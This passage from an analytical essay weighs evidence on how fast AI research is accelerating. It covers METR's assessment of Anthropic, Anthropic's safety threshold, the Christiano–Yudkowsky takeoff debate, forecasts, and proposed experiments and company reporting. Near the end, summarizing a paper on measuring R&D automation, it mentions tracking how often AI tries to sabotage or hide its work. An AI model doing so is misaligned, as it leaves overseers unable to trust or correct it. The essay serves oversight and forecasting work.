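If extra code is of little use without more of the other work, researchers will spend less time coding as it gets faster, so AI must have sped up coding enormously for them to produce eight times as much code. A much smaller speed-up explains the same rise if code is a good substitute for other work, because researchers will then spend most of their time coding. Extra code also adds more to research in that case, so the estimate of the overall research speed-up is nearly the same either way. Code and other work cannot be perfect complements, because then even instant coding would let researchers do only twice as much of everything, including coding.

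The calculation leaves out any help AI gives with other work, so it could be too low. A more serious problem is that it assumes a line of code is worth as much as it was before. In METR's first trial, the ten developers with usable data wrote about 1.8 times as many lines per task when they could use AI, with an interval from 1.2 to 2.6. Dividing the eightfold rise in code by 1.8 leaves a 4.4-fold rise, and a 2.1-fold gain in output. If AI makes the code for a task only 1.5 times as long, but half of the code left after that adjustment is code nobody would have bothered to write by hand, the gain falls to 1.6-fold.

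Researchers may also spend more time coding because it has become more enjoyable, whether or not this helps their research. Kwa thought the speed-up was probably still above two, with a central estimate of about 2.5, but he said this was his own opinion and that others at METR disagreed. He has good reason to say that the eightfold figure is hard to explain if AI has helped only slightly. His claim that the speed-up is above two is much less certain, because plausible corrections could bring the estimate below that.

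If AI multiplied researchers' output by 2.5, research as a whole would speed up by less than that, because experiments still need compute. If labour has a weight of 0.55 in research and compute 0.45, research would be 2.5^0.55 ≈ 1.7 times as fast. Doubling the pace of research would then take a 3.5-fold gain in researchers' output.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence on the pace of progress itself comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it at Anthropic for the eleven weeks to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR did not ask to try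 the unreleased models. It took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its AI for free, mostly to analyse data.

METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index from Epoch AI. It estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The index also depends on an assumption about how the difficulty of its test questions is spread out, which determines whether a ten-point gain near the top is as large as one lower down. With other assumptions, METR's estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9. Brinsa notes that METR thought most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well, so the wider range is a better guide to what the scores can establish.

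The estimate also fell, to 1.4, when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that the scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models to tests less than other companies do. If the earlier scores were too low, Anthropic's progress accelerated less than it appeared to.

METR also considered evidence beyond the index, some of which it could not publish. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and results that someone can grade. They would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The models may have improved less at open-ended work, such as deciding what to try next.

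### How much of the acceleration is due to AI?

A company can also speed up for reasons other than AI, such as hiring or buying more chips. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It thought that factors other than AI had probably mattered a good deal in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps about 80%. This estimate was subjective, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

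The research speed-up is the pace of progress with AI's help divided by the pace without it, so its size depends on the 80% figure. If the pace has gone from 1 to 2 and AI supplied 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2, so AI makes progress 2/1.2 ≈ 1.7 times as fast. The speed-up would be about 1.2 if the pace rose only to 1.3, and about 2.1 if it rose to 3. These figures leave out any help AI was already giving before October 2025.

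AI was mainly helping people do research at this point. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model. Researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life", early results suggesting that it might do so soon. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

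Outsiders cannot check that last finding, because Anthropic used its right to remove non-public information to cut most of the evidence METR had found most informative. This included intermediate measures of progress, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. That concern is reasonable, but outsiders would need the missing figures to estimate r, the returns to research effort, at a company whose AI is doing a growing share of the research.

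METR disclosed some other weaknesses in the process. Anthropic dropped, before METR had reached any conclusion, a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety and making models more capable. A member of METR's team had also turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

METR said the true acceleration might be higher than its estimate if AI is closer to automating research than the published figures suggest. It might be lower if other factors contributed more to the speedup, or if Anthropic had been unusually slow before October 2025, which would make an ordinary pace afterwards look fast. Many of the tests are also close to *saturated*, meaning that the best models answer nearly everything correctly, so differences between new models are harder to measure.

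### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy sets a warning threshold for faster AI progress. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company meets this threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if AI plausibly explains the increase.

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but acknowledged that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less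 than two".

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low. It disagrees about whether those models had crossed the threshold, which METR thought was plausible. The dispute is over a few hundredths in a quantity that nobody can measure to within a few tenths, so the evidence could not settle it. METR's strongest criticism is of how Anthropic reported its uncertainty, since Anthropic acknowledged a possibility in its private report that its public one seemed to rule out.

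In early November Anthropic told prospective investors, in a filing for its planned share sale, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it amended the filing to say that it had done so. The company said it based this on its overall rate of progress and the progress it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from its current models. The policy counts expected progress as well as observed progress, so Anthropic's statement does not independently confirm that AI had already doubled the pace.

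METR's figure does not settle the matter either. METR compared recent progress with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, while Anthropic's threshold uses the *fastest* sustained rate before AI contributed much. If Anthropic's progress was unusually slow for part of METR's comparison period, a doubling by METR's measure is less than a doubling by Anthropic's.

### If the acceleration compounds

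Cotra thinks METR's finding is the most important news about AI risk in a couple of years. She works for METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. Her argument starts by inferring the speed of researchers from the pace of progress, the reverse of the example at the start of this section.

If AI speeds up algorithmic progress but not the growth of training compute, algorithms must improve more than twice as fast to double the overall pace. They must improve three times as fast if algorithms and training compute each normally supply half of progress, or 2.5 times as fast if algorithms supply two-thirds. Cotra uses a range of two to three because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain. If labour and compute for experiments matter equally in finding better algorithms, the gain in labour has to be the square of the algorithmic speedup,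 or four to nine times.

The gain from AI also has to keep growing. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so a company that wants to stay at twice its old pace must increase its research effort faster too. If tripling effort each year was just enough to sustain the old pace, sustaining twice that pace requires effort to grow ninefold each year. Human staff cannot grow that quickly, so AI has to provide the rest of the growth. Cotra concludes that AI may now make researchers about ten times as fast.

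Cotra notes that her tenfold figure agrees surprisingly well with the twelvefold figure from the staff polls. The agreement is weak support, because METR regarded the polls as very loose evidence and Cotra's figure follows from her assumptions about compute. If σ were 0.5, with equal weights on compute and labour, extra labour could at most double research effort, so AI labour alone could not make algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast. So if METR is right about both the acceleration and its cause, either compute limits research less than this σ implies or AI is helping researchers get more from each experiment.

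Cotra's extrapolation, which she calls naive, assumes that the acceleration compounds as models improve. If it did, superintelligence would arrive within a year. The table gives a simplified version with invented rates. It starts with progress at twice the old pace and shows how many months it would take to make a given number of years' progress at the old pace.

| Progress, in years at the old pace | Pace stays at double | Pace doubles again after every two years' worth of progress | Pace doubles again after every year's worth |
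| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 2 | 12 months | 12 months | 9 months |
| 4 | 24 months | 18 months | 11 months |
| 10 | 60 months | 23 months | 12 months |

Ten years' worth of progress takes five years in the first column and one in the last. Both start from the same twofold acceleration, so the forecast depends almost entirely on how the pace changes after that. The last two columns show the accelerating growth that occurs when r is above 1. METR's headline figure is not enough to tell whether Anthropic is on such a path, because it only compares the average pace before October 2025 with the average pace afterwards. That comparison can detect one increase, but it can't show that the increases will continue.

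A forecast of superintelligence within a year also depends on several other assumptions. AI would have to take over the parts of research that still need people, including judging which ideas to pursue. Companies would have to work around limits on compute for experiments and the time training runs take. Current methods would have to be capable of producing superintelligence, and extrapolating from test scores would have to be a valid way to estimate how far away it is.

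Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the short forecast should be taken seriously. He cites a separate extrapolation by Benjamin Todd from Anthropic's automation index, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and may do nearly all of it by the end of that year. Todd's extrapolation avoids the difficulties with test scores, but it assumes that the remaining tasks will be no harder to automate than those AI took over between February and August. They include the tasks Claude was worst at, so the index's growth could easily slow as it rises.

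### A steeper slope or a jump?

A twofold acceleration could come from a lasting change in the rate of progress or from one large gain that raised the average. The difference matters to the takeoff dispute because only the second is a jump. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was ahead of a model from about two months earlier by more than eight months of progress at the earlier rate. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research, without giving details. If it was right, people were still supplying the decisive ideas, and at least one of them was secret.

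Mowshowitz thinks the unreleased models rule out the idea that Mythos was a one-time jump and the rate of progress otherwise stayed the same, which one could argue from public models alone. Adding the unreleased models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9, because scores kept climbing quickly after the jump. METR also thought these models made a lasting change more plausible than a one-time jump. However, a few more models are not much evidence, and similar data have been hard to interpret before. When Epoch AI compared possible curves for AI progress in general, several kinds of accelerating curve fitted almost as well as a jump followed by a steeper line.

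The longer history at Anthropic fits Christiano's expectation that mediocre self-improvers would come first. AI went from suggesting code to writing most of it, and then to leading a quarter of the research tasks, though it still could not do the most important work alone. This counts against the version of the sudden-jump view where AI contributes almost nothing to its own improvement until it can do the whole job. The history is still consistent with Yudkowsky's suggestion that a threshold lies further on, because a chain reaction also grows steadily more responsive as it approaches *k* = 1.

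An index of current models' scores also contains no information about a method that nobody has made work yet, such as the brain-like AI that Byrnes expects. Faster research might lead people to discover such a method sooner, since AI that lets them test ideas they used to skip could help with unfashionable ideas too.

The acceleration may also affect how far one company gets ahead. If a leader moves twice as fast as a rival, its lead grows each year by one year of the rival's progress. METR examined only Anthropic, so it could not say whether competitors had sped up as much. Its access did show how incomplete public information can be, because Anthropic's staff were already using models that no outsider could test, including to help build the next ones.

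## Which observations would tell the two views apart?

Soares's account of the dispute is hard to test directly because progress should be steady if people already have the basic insights that AGI requires, and also if a large insight is missing, until somebody finds it. In the same 2021 conversation, Soares noticed that each side had trouble using the other's model. Yudkowsky and Bensinger could not apply gradualism without wrongly predicting that Steve Jobs would have near-equals. Christiano and Karnofsky could not assume that secrets are common without wrongly predicting that start-ups in physical technology would transform their industries.

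Yudkowsky suspected that gradualists decide which cases their rule covers after seeing how the cases turned out. He compared this to claiming that a coin always lands heads on "Heady" occasions, when identifying a Heady occasion involves looking at the coin. Christiano replied that batteries, solar panels and microscopes have an uneventful year almost every year, so Yudkowsky must expect such years too, or he would be surprised all the time. Christiano concluded that they must disagree about AGI in particular.

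Written forecasts help with both complaints because they are more reliable than memory. In 2021 Yudkowsky recalled that expert forecasters had given AlphaGo about a 20% chance of beating Lee Sedol. A reader found records of 65% on one forecasting site and 64% on another just before the match. *Continuity assumptions* suggests that even good records probably wouldn't settle much, because researchers' intuitions about smoothness come from how they do mathematics, and clever people can reinterpret almost any single result to fit them.

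### The Olympiad bet

In November 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky found a disagreement that would be settled within four years. It was about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), an annual contest in which the world's best school students get nine hours to solve six problems. Christiano set out the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022). He gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold in any year from 2022 to 2025, under the contest's time limits, while Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, which he defined by a rule that usually picked problem 6.

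They had left the bet's deadline ambiguous. Yudkowsky had originally talked about the ability existing by the end of 2025, several months after the contest. In a comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano said he hoped to settle the bet by whether the AI existed before the contest.

In July 2025, Google and OpenAI each announced that an experimental language model had solved the first five of that year's six problems, just enough for gold. The prediction market resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed the result.

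Yudkowsky had given gold twice the probability that Christiano had, so the result favours Yudkowsky's forecast by a factor of two. If no AI had won gold, the result would have favoured Christiano's forecast by a factor of only 0.92/0.84 ≈ 1.1. Christiano first suggested that observers should change how much they trusted each man by these factors, but withdrew the suggestion because neither of them had thought carefully about the question.

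Christiano had also said that gold would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to about 50%. Since he gave gold an 8% chance overall, the second change implies that he thought gold was about 13% likely if takeoff would be hard and 6% likely if it would not. He reasoned that gold would show that progress depends more on where people put their engineering effort than on slow, smooth growth in scale.

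But he also said in advance that gold would be weak evidence about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields. Few people had worked on automated theorem proving, so there was no good trend to break. It tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in.

The way the models won gold gives even less support to a jump. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) used difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team. The five problems the models solved were rated from 5 to 25, and the sixth was rated 50. Two months earlier, a Google model had solved a problem rated 30 from the US national contest, and Google's specialised system AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 in 2024. The contest happened to have no problems in the range that would have revealed a new ability. The models did show greater reliability, since each had only one submission and made no logical errors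 in five proofs.

The post *LLM Gold on the IMO was predictable using METR HCAST extrapolation* argues that even the gold medal fitted a smooth trend. OpenAI's model o3 could complete 20-minute tasks 80% of the time. Three doublings over nine months would raise that to 160 minutes, more than the average of 90 minutes that contestants have per problem. One reply fairly objected that this was hindsight, since the post shortened the usual doubling time to three months for mathematics after the result was known. Still, the calculation shows how a forecaster can be badly wrong about a date without any sudden jump in progress. Yudkowsky won on the speed of progress, but that doesn't settle whether progress was smooth.

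### Other forecasts from 2021

In a comment on a transcript of the debate, Christiano forecast that human researchers would double the efficiency of AI methods about once a year. Once AI was doing most of the work, he expected progress to be "maybe 2x faster", with a doubling every six months, and to accelerate from there.

Christiano may have underestimated how much faster progress would be once AI did most of the research. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had already roughly doubled in speed, which is about the increase he forecast, but Claude led only about a quarter of the company's AI research in August 2026. If the estimate is right, progress will probably be more than twice as fast by the time AI does most of the research. His starting point was also too slow, because efficiency had already been tripling each year, or doubling every seven and a half months, before AI helped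 much. But his expectation that AI's contribution would begin at a pace people could follow has held up so far.

He also expected AI to be a giant industry by the time it transformed the world. The leading models do come from companies with enormous computing budgets, and no small team has overtaken them with a neglected method. More specifically, he forecast that AI and hardware companies would make up 10% to 20% of the world economy when AI took over its own improvement, and they are still far from that size. In the comments on the debate, he said that a fast takeoff would most likely happen while AI companies were only about 1% of the economy. A takeoff in the next year or two would therefore look more like his fast scenario than the slow one he thought more likely.

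In the same comments, Christiano said AI would quite possibly look fairly different within 20 years, but probably not within five. Those five years have passed, and companies still build their best systems by training large neural networks on text, although training on problems with checkable answers has become much more important. This counts modestly in Christiano's favor, since Yudkowsky had not predicted the opposite.

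Yudkowsky's predictions are harder to judge because he made few about the years before superintelligence. He said it would not surprise him if the final stage began in 2022 and was over by 2024. That did not happen, but he had not said it was likely and was objecting to people who ruled it out.

Yudkowsky was more definite about the economy, which he expected to stay on trend until the end. World growth is still about 3% a year, which fits his prediction. But Christiano did not expect output to be doubling in four years by now either, so ordinary growth in 2026 hardly favours one view over the other.

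The two men also tried to bet on this. Yudkowsky listed three things he thought were more likely on Christiano's view than on his own: ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year, a training run costing $10 trillion, and world output doubling within four years before the world ends. Christiano thought they really disagreed only about the last. They could not find good terms, because Yudkowsky could win only once the end was so close that the money would be useless.

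### Revenue as a test

In 2023 Christiano proposed a test that would give results sooner. He estimated that general-purpose AI models would earn about $1 billion that year. He argued that on the gradualist view, their annual earnings should reach tens of trillions of dollars before growth becomes explosive, while on the sudden-jump view, takeoff should start when earnings are lower. He assumed it was equally likely to start in each tenfold range between $10 million and $10 trillion.

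By the time revenue reached $1 billion, two of the six ranges had passed with no takeoff, which ruled out a third of what the sudden-jump view had predicted. The evidence therefore favoured gradualism by a factor of 1/(2/3) = 1.5. If there were still no takeoff at $100 billion, the factor would be 3.

Byrnes objected that his view made no prediction about language model revenue, because he did not regard language models as an early form of AGI. He compared Christiano's method to faulting the law of conservation of energy for not predicting the half-life of tritium. Christiano answered that anyone who expects a sudden takeoff must expect other kinds of AI not to transform the world first.

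Christiano is right that the sudden-jump view rules something out, but his factors of 1.5 and 3 depend on the range he chose for that view. Byrnes suggested that language models might level off after becoming about as important as the internet. Someone who had expected that would have predicted $100 billion in revenue as confidently as Christiano did, so reaching that figure should not change their mind. Revenue becomes a strong test only when it passes the level where such a person expected it to stop. People who hold the sudden-jump view would make the test much more useful by naming that level now.

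### Forecasts of faster research

*AI 2027* is a scenario that Kokotajlo, Lifland and three co-authors published in April 2025. In it, AI makes the leading company's algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast in early 2026 and three times as fast by January 2027. Based on METR's findings, Mowshowitz thinks the real world is several months ahead of this schedule.

METR's figure needs correcting before it can be compared with the scenario's, because METR measured overall progress, which depends on larger training runs as well as better algorithms. If AI made overall progress about 1.7 times as fast, and algorithms normally supply between half and two-thirds of progress, then algorithms were improving 2 to 2.4 times as fast in October 2026, which is roughly on the scenario's schedule. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026, according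 to Mowshowitz.

*AI 2027* has predicted the speed of progress well so far. Its research speed-ups rise step by step, so this success is not evidence of a jump. It is also weak evidence for the scenario's forecast of superintelligence by the end of 2027, because many slower forecasts also include a doubling of research speed at some point.

METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (August 2025) is a small survey that looked for observations that would bring forecasters closer together. Eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with excellent forecasting records on other subjects, estimated the chance that AI progress would triple in speed before 2029. Tripling meant that effective compute would grow as much in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

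| Condition | Specialists (median) | Superforecasters (median) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI beats human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month | 20.5% | 18% |

If AI did well on month-long projects, most of the disagreement between the specialists and the superforecasters would disappear, almost entirely because the superforecasters would change their minds. Better scores on a test with day-long tasks would change little, since both groups already expected them. The groups also disagreed about effects on society, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year. The specialists' median probability was above 18% for every extreme event in the survey, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. A tenfold acceleration of AI progress would not eliminate this difference.

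The survey had only 18 participants, so its results are only suggestive. They do show that people can agree about what would make AI progress faster while disagreeing completely about what would happen next. The survey had no question about whether progress would come in jumps.

### What each view predicts next

The table lists observations that might help tell the two views apart. Some have little value because both views predict them, and others would come too late for people to use.

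| Observation | Gradualist view | Sudden-jump view | Value as evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test scores rise every year | Yes | Yes | None: both predict it |
| AI makes research several times faster | Yes, in stages | Possibly | Weak: both allow it |
| Leader's margin over rivals | Months; rivals soon catch up | Grows abruptly until nobody can catch up | Strong, but may come too late |
| Share of gains from the few largest ideas | Falls as the field grows | Stays high, or one new idea exceeds years of other work | Strong, and available early |
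| Software gains with compute held fixed | Continuous, perhaps accelerating | Ordinary until a key idea, then enormous | Weak now: both predict ordinary gains |
| Generation time | Shortens over many rounds | Falls from months to days or hours very quickly | Strong, but probably too late |
| New systems compared with forecasts from earlier ones | Months early or late | Usually close, then years early | Strong; early warning if the first large miss is in a limited area |
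| Economic effects before superhuman AI | Very large | Small, with growth near trend | Strong if large; too late if small |
| Output doubles in one year with no four-year doubling first | No | Yes, if it doubles at all | Too late |

A lead is better measured in time than in capability, because faster progress widens the capability gap even when the lead in time stays the same. Even a lead that grows from six months to twelve could come from one company using its own AI to work faster. Growth of two years in a single month would be much better evidence of a jump.

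Christiano predicted in 2021 that AI progress would become less jumpy as the field grew, so the share of gains from the largest ideas directly tests his view. The evidence up to 2023, in which the Transformer dominated, does not support his prediction. The years since then would provide a better test because the field is now far larger, but nobody has yet published a comparable breakdown for them.

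A few years of smooth progress are only weak evidence for the gradualist view. *Continuous takeoff is a bad name* describes both views as the same random process with different settings, where insights are large and rare on the fast view and small and frequent on the gradualist one. If large insights arrive once a decade on average, the chance of seeing none in three years is 74%, so three smooth years favour the gradualist view by a factor of only 1/0.74 ≈ 1.35.

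Comparing new systems with forecasts is more informative because it needs only one new system. Suppose a company's models gain 14 points a year on some index, and it predicts before training that its next model will score 170. A score of 175 would be about four months early, which is consistent with both views. A score of 198 would be two years early. The company has to record the forecast before it sees any results from the new method, because a later forecast would take those results into account and hide the surprise.

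*Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress* gives the sizes of some industries where AI could have large economic effects early, despite regulation in others. Shulman pointed out that software was a market of nearly half a trillion dollars, finance was worth over a trillion, and sales and marketing were also large. Christiano's model of the economy would be wrong if AI could do most of this work and economic growth still stayed near 3%, while Yudkowsky's would be wrong if growth rose to 10% when AI was still clearly below human level in research.

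A lack of faster economic growth would be poor evidence that there is still time to act. Kokotajlo has argued that, well before economic growth accelerates, AI could pass a point after which people can no longer change the outcome. Someone who waited for output figures to decide between the two views might learn the answer too late to act on it.

### How a fast takeoff can count against a jump

*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* points out that many of Yudkowsky's 2008 arguments for a fast takeoff can also support one that is fast and continuous. Signs of a short takeoff therefore don't necessarily favor his view, although many people treat them as support for it. A calculation with three hypotheses shows this more clearly than one with two.

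Suppose that over the next year AI goes from doubling the speed of research to quadrupling it, and each new model scores close to what its developer predicted. All the probabilities below are invented.

| Hypothesis | Probability before | Chance of this year if true | Product | Probability after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jump, then a short takeoff | 20% | 15% | 3% | 12% |
| Smooth and short takeoff | 30% | 60% | 18% | 69% |
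| Smooth and long takeoff | 50% | 10% | 5% | 19% |

The products add up to 26%, and dividing each product by this total gives the last column. The probability of a short takeoff, with or without a jump, rises from 50% to 81%. The probability of a jump falls from 20% to 12%.

The jump loses probability because it predicted this year less well than the alternatives did on average. The 15% reflects an assumption that, if a decisive insight is missing, AI built without it should struggle to quadruple the speed of research. A reader who thinks such AI could easily do this might use 40% instead, and the probability of a jump would then rise to 26%. In this example, the probability of a jump rises only if the figure used in place of 15% is above about 29%, so people who hold the sudden-jump view need to say how much they expect current methods to speed up research before the insight arrives.

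Now suppose that a little-known method produces a system two years ahead of every forecast. If the chance of this in a given year is 10% under the jump hypothesis and 1% under each of the others, seeing it raises the probability of the jump hypothesis from 12% to 57%. Because smooth progress lowers that probability slowly and a single real jump would raise it sharply, it is reasonable to keep preparing for a jump even after several years of evidence against one.

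### Experiments that could settle parts of the dispute

Some of the disputed quantities could be measured now. In 2025, Ho and Whitfill called for experiments because researchers, compute and software all grew together in the historical data, so those data cannot show whether AI research would accelerate on its own. An experiment could change one of the three factors at a time.

One good test would measure how easily labour can replace compute in AI research, which economists call the elasticity of substitution. A company could give several groups the same research problem and the same compute for experiments, but very different numbers of AI researchers. If labour and compute have equal weights, a group with ten times the labour should produce only about 2.4 times as much with an elasticity of 2 as with an elasticity of 0.5, and noise could easily hide that difference. With 1,000 times the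 labour, it should produce more than 100 times as much, which even a rough experiment could detect. A company couldn't hire 1,000 times as many human researchers, but it can run 1,000 copies of an AI. The result would apply most clearly to small problems, so the company would have to repeat the experiment at several sizes to see whether the elasticity changes.

A company could also keep one team's compute fixed for a year and measure how much more efficient its methods become. This would test the main assumption behind a software intelligence explosion, but the result would be convincing only if the team didn't use discoveries from colleagues with more chips.

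Another experiment would measure how much a better model helps with research. In METR's later trial, developers did not want to work without AI, but they might accept being randomly assigned either the newest model or the previous one. For acceleration to sustain itself, each point of improvement on Epoch AI's index would have to raise research effort by about 15%, so a model that is 5 points better would have to double it. At the best current estimate of 9% per point, the same model would raise research effort only about 1.5-fold. A trial with enough tasks could tell these results apart, although it would miss benefits that take longer than a few months to appear.

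Researchers could test how much large ideas matter by repeating the ablation experiments of Gundlach and colleagues at several scales on methods developed since 2023. This would be expensive because some methods help mainly in large training runs.

These experiments would measure how existing methods improve and whether that process could accelerate by itself, but none of them can show whether a decisive insight remains undiscovered. If the process could not accelerate by itself, a fast takeoff would need new hardware, automation outside software or a large new idea. It would then be much clearer what gradualists and people who expect a jump disagree about.

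### What only the companies know

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 ways to track how much of AI research is done by AI and what effects this has. They include the compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability, how researchers spend their time, how many researchers a company employs, how it divides its compute among activities, and what share of its research budget goes to compute. Others relate to human control, including how much AI takes part in high-stakes decisions and how often it tries to sabotage or hide its work.

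The paper recommends using the measures together because each can be misleading on its own. For example, rising spending on compute relative to salaries might mean that AI is replacing researchers, or only that training runs have become more expensive. The evidence of automation would be stronger if a company had fewer researchers and used more compute to run its own AI.

These measures would be much better for detecting a gradual acceleration than for predicting a jump. Compute efficiency is the most useful for both, but a yearly average would not show whether a fivefold gain came from fifty ideas or one. To show this, companies would need to record gains monthly and note which methods produced them.

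Outsiders can estimate some of this from public sources, including the number of researchers and, roughly, how companies use their compute. Only the companies have data on the scores of unreleased models, the results of failed experiments, the contribution of each new method, and the time between internal models. They also know how accurate their own forecasts have been. According to Mowshowitz, the data Anthropic showed METR included forecasts of a future model's results, which a test for jumps requires.

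Secrecy can also make smooth progress look like a jump. Christiano pointed out in 2021 that a company might put 20 person-years of work into a project before announcing it. Its staff would see a series of improving versions, while everyone else would see a useless method followed by an excellent one. He thought such surprises were becoming rarer. The public cannot check this without records from inside the companies.

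Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting for the most sensitive measures, perhaps publishing only totals for the whole industry. Totals would protect trade secrets but hide one company pulling away from the rest, so an auditor or government office would need each company's figures to notice that. Companies could also deposit dated forecasts with an auditor before each large training run and let the auditor publish only how far each forecast was from the finished model's results. This would reveal little about the companies' methods and give the public the most direct evidence of whether AI progress is still following its earlier trend.
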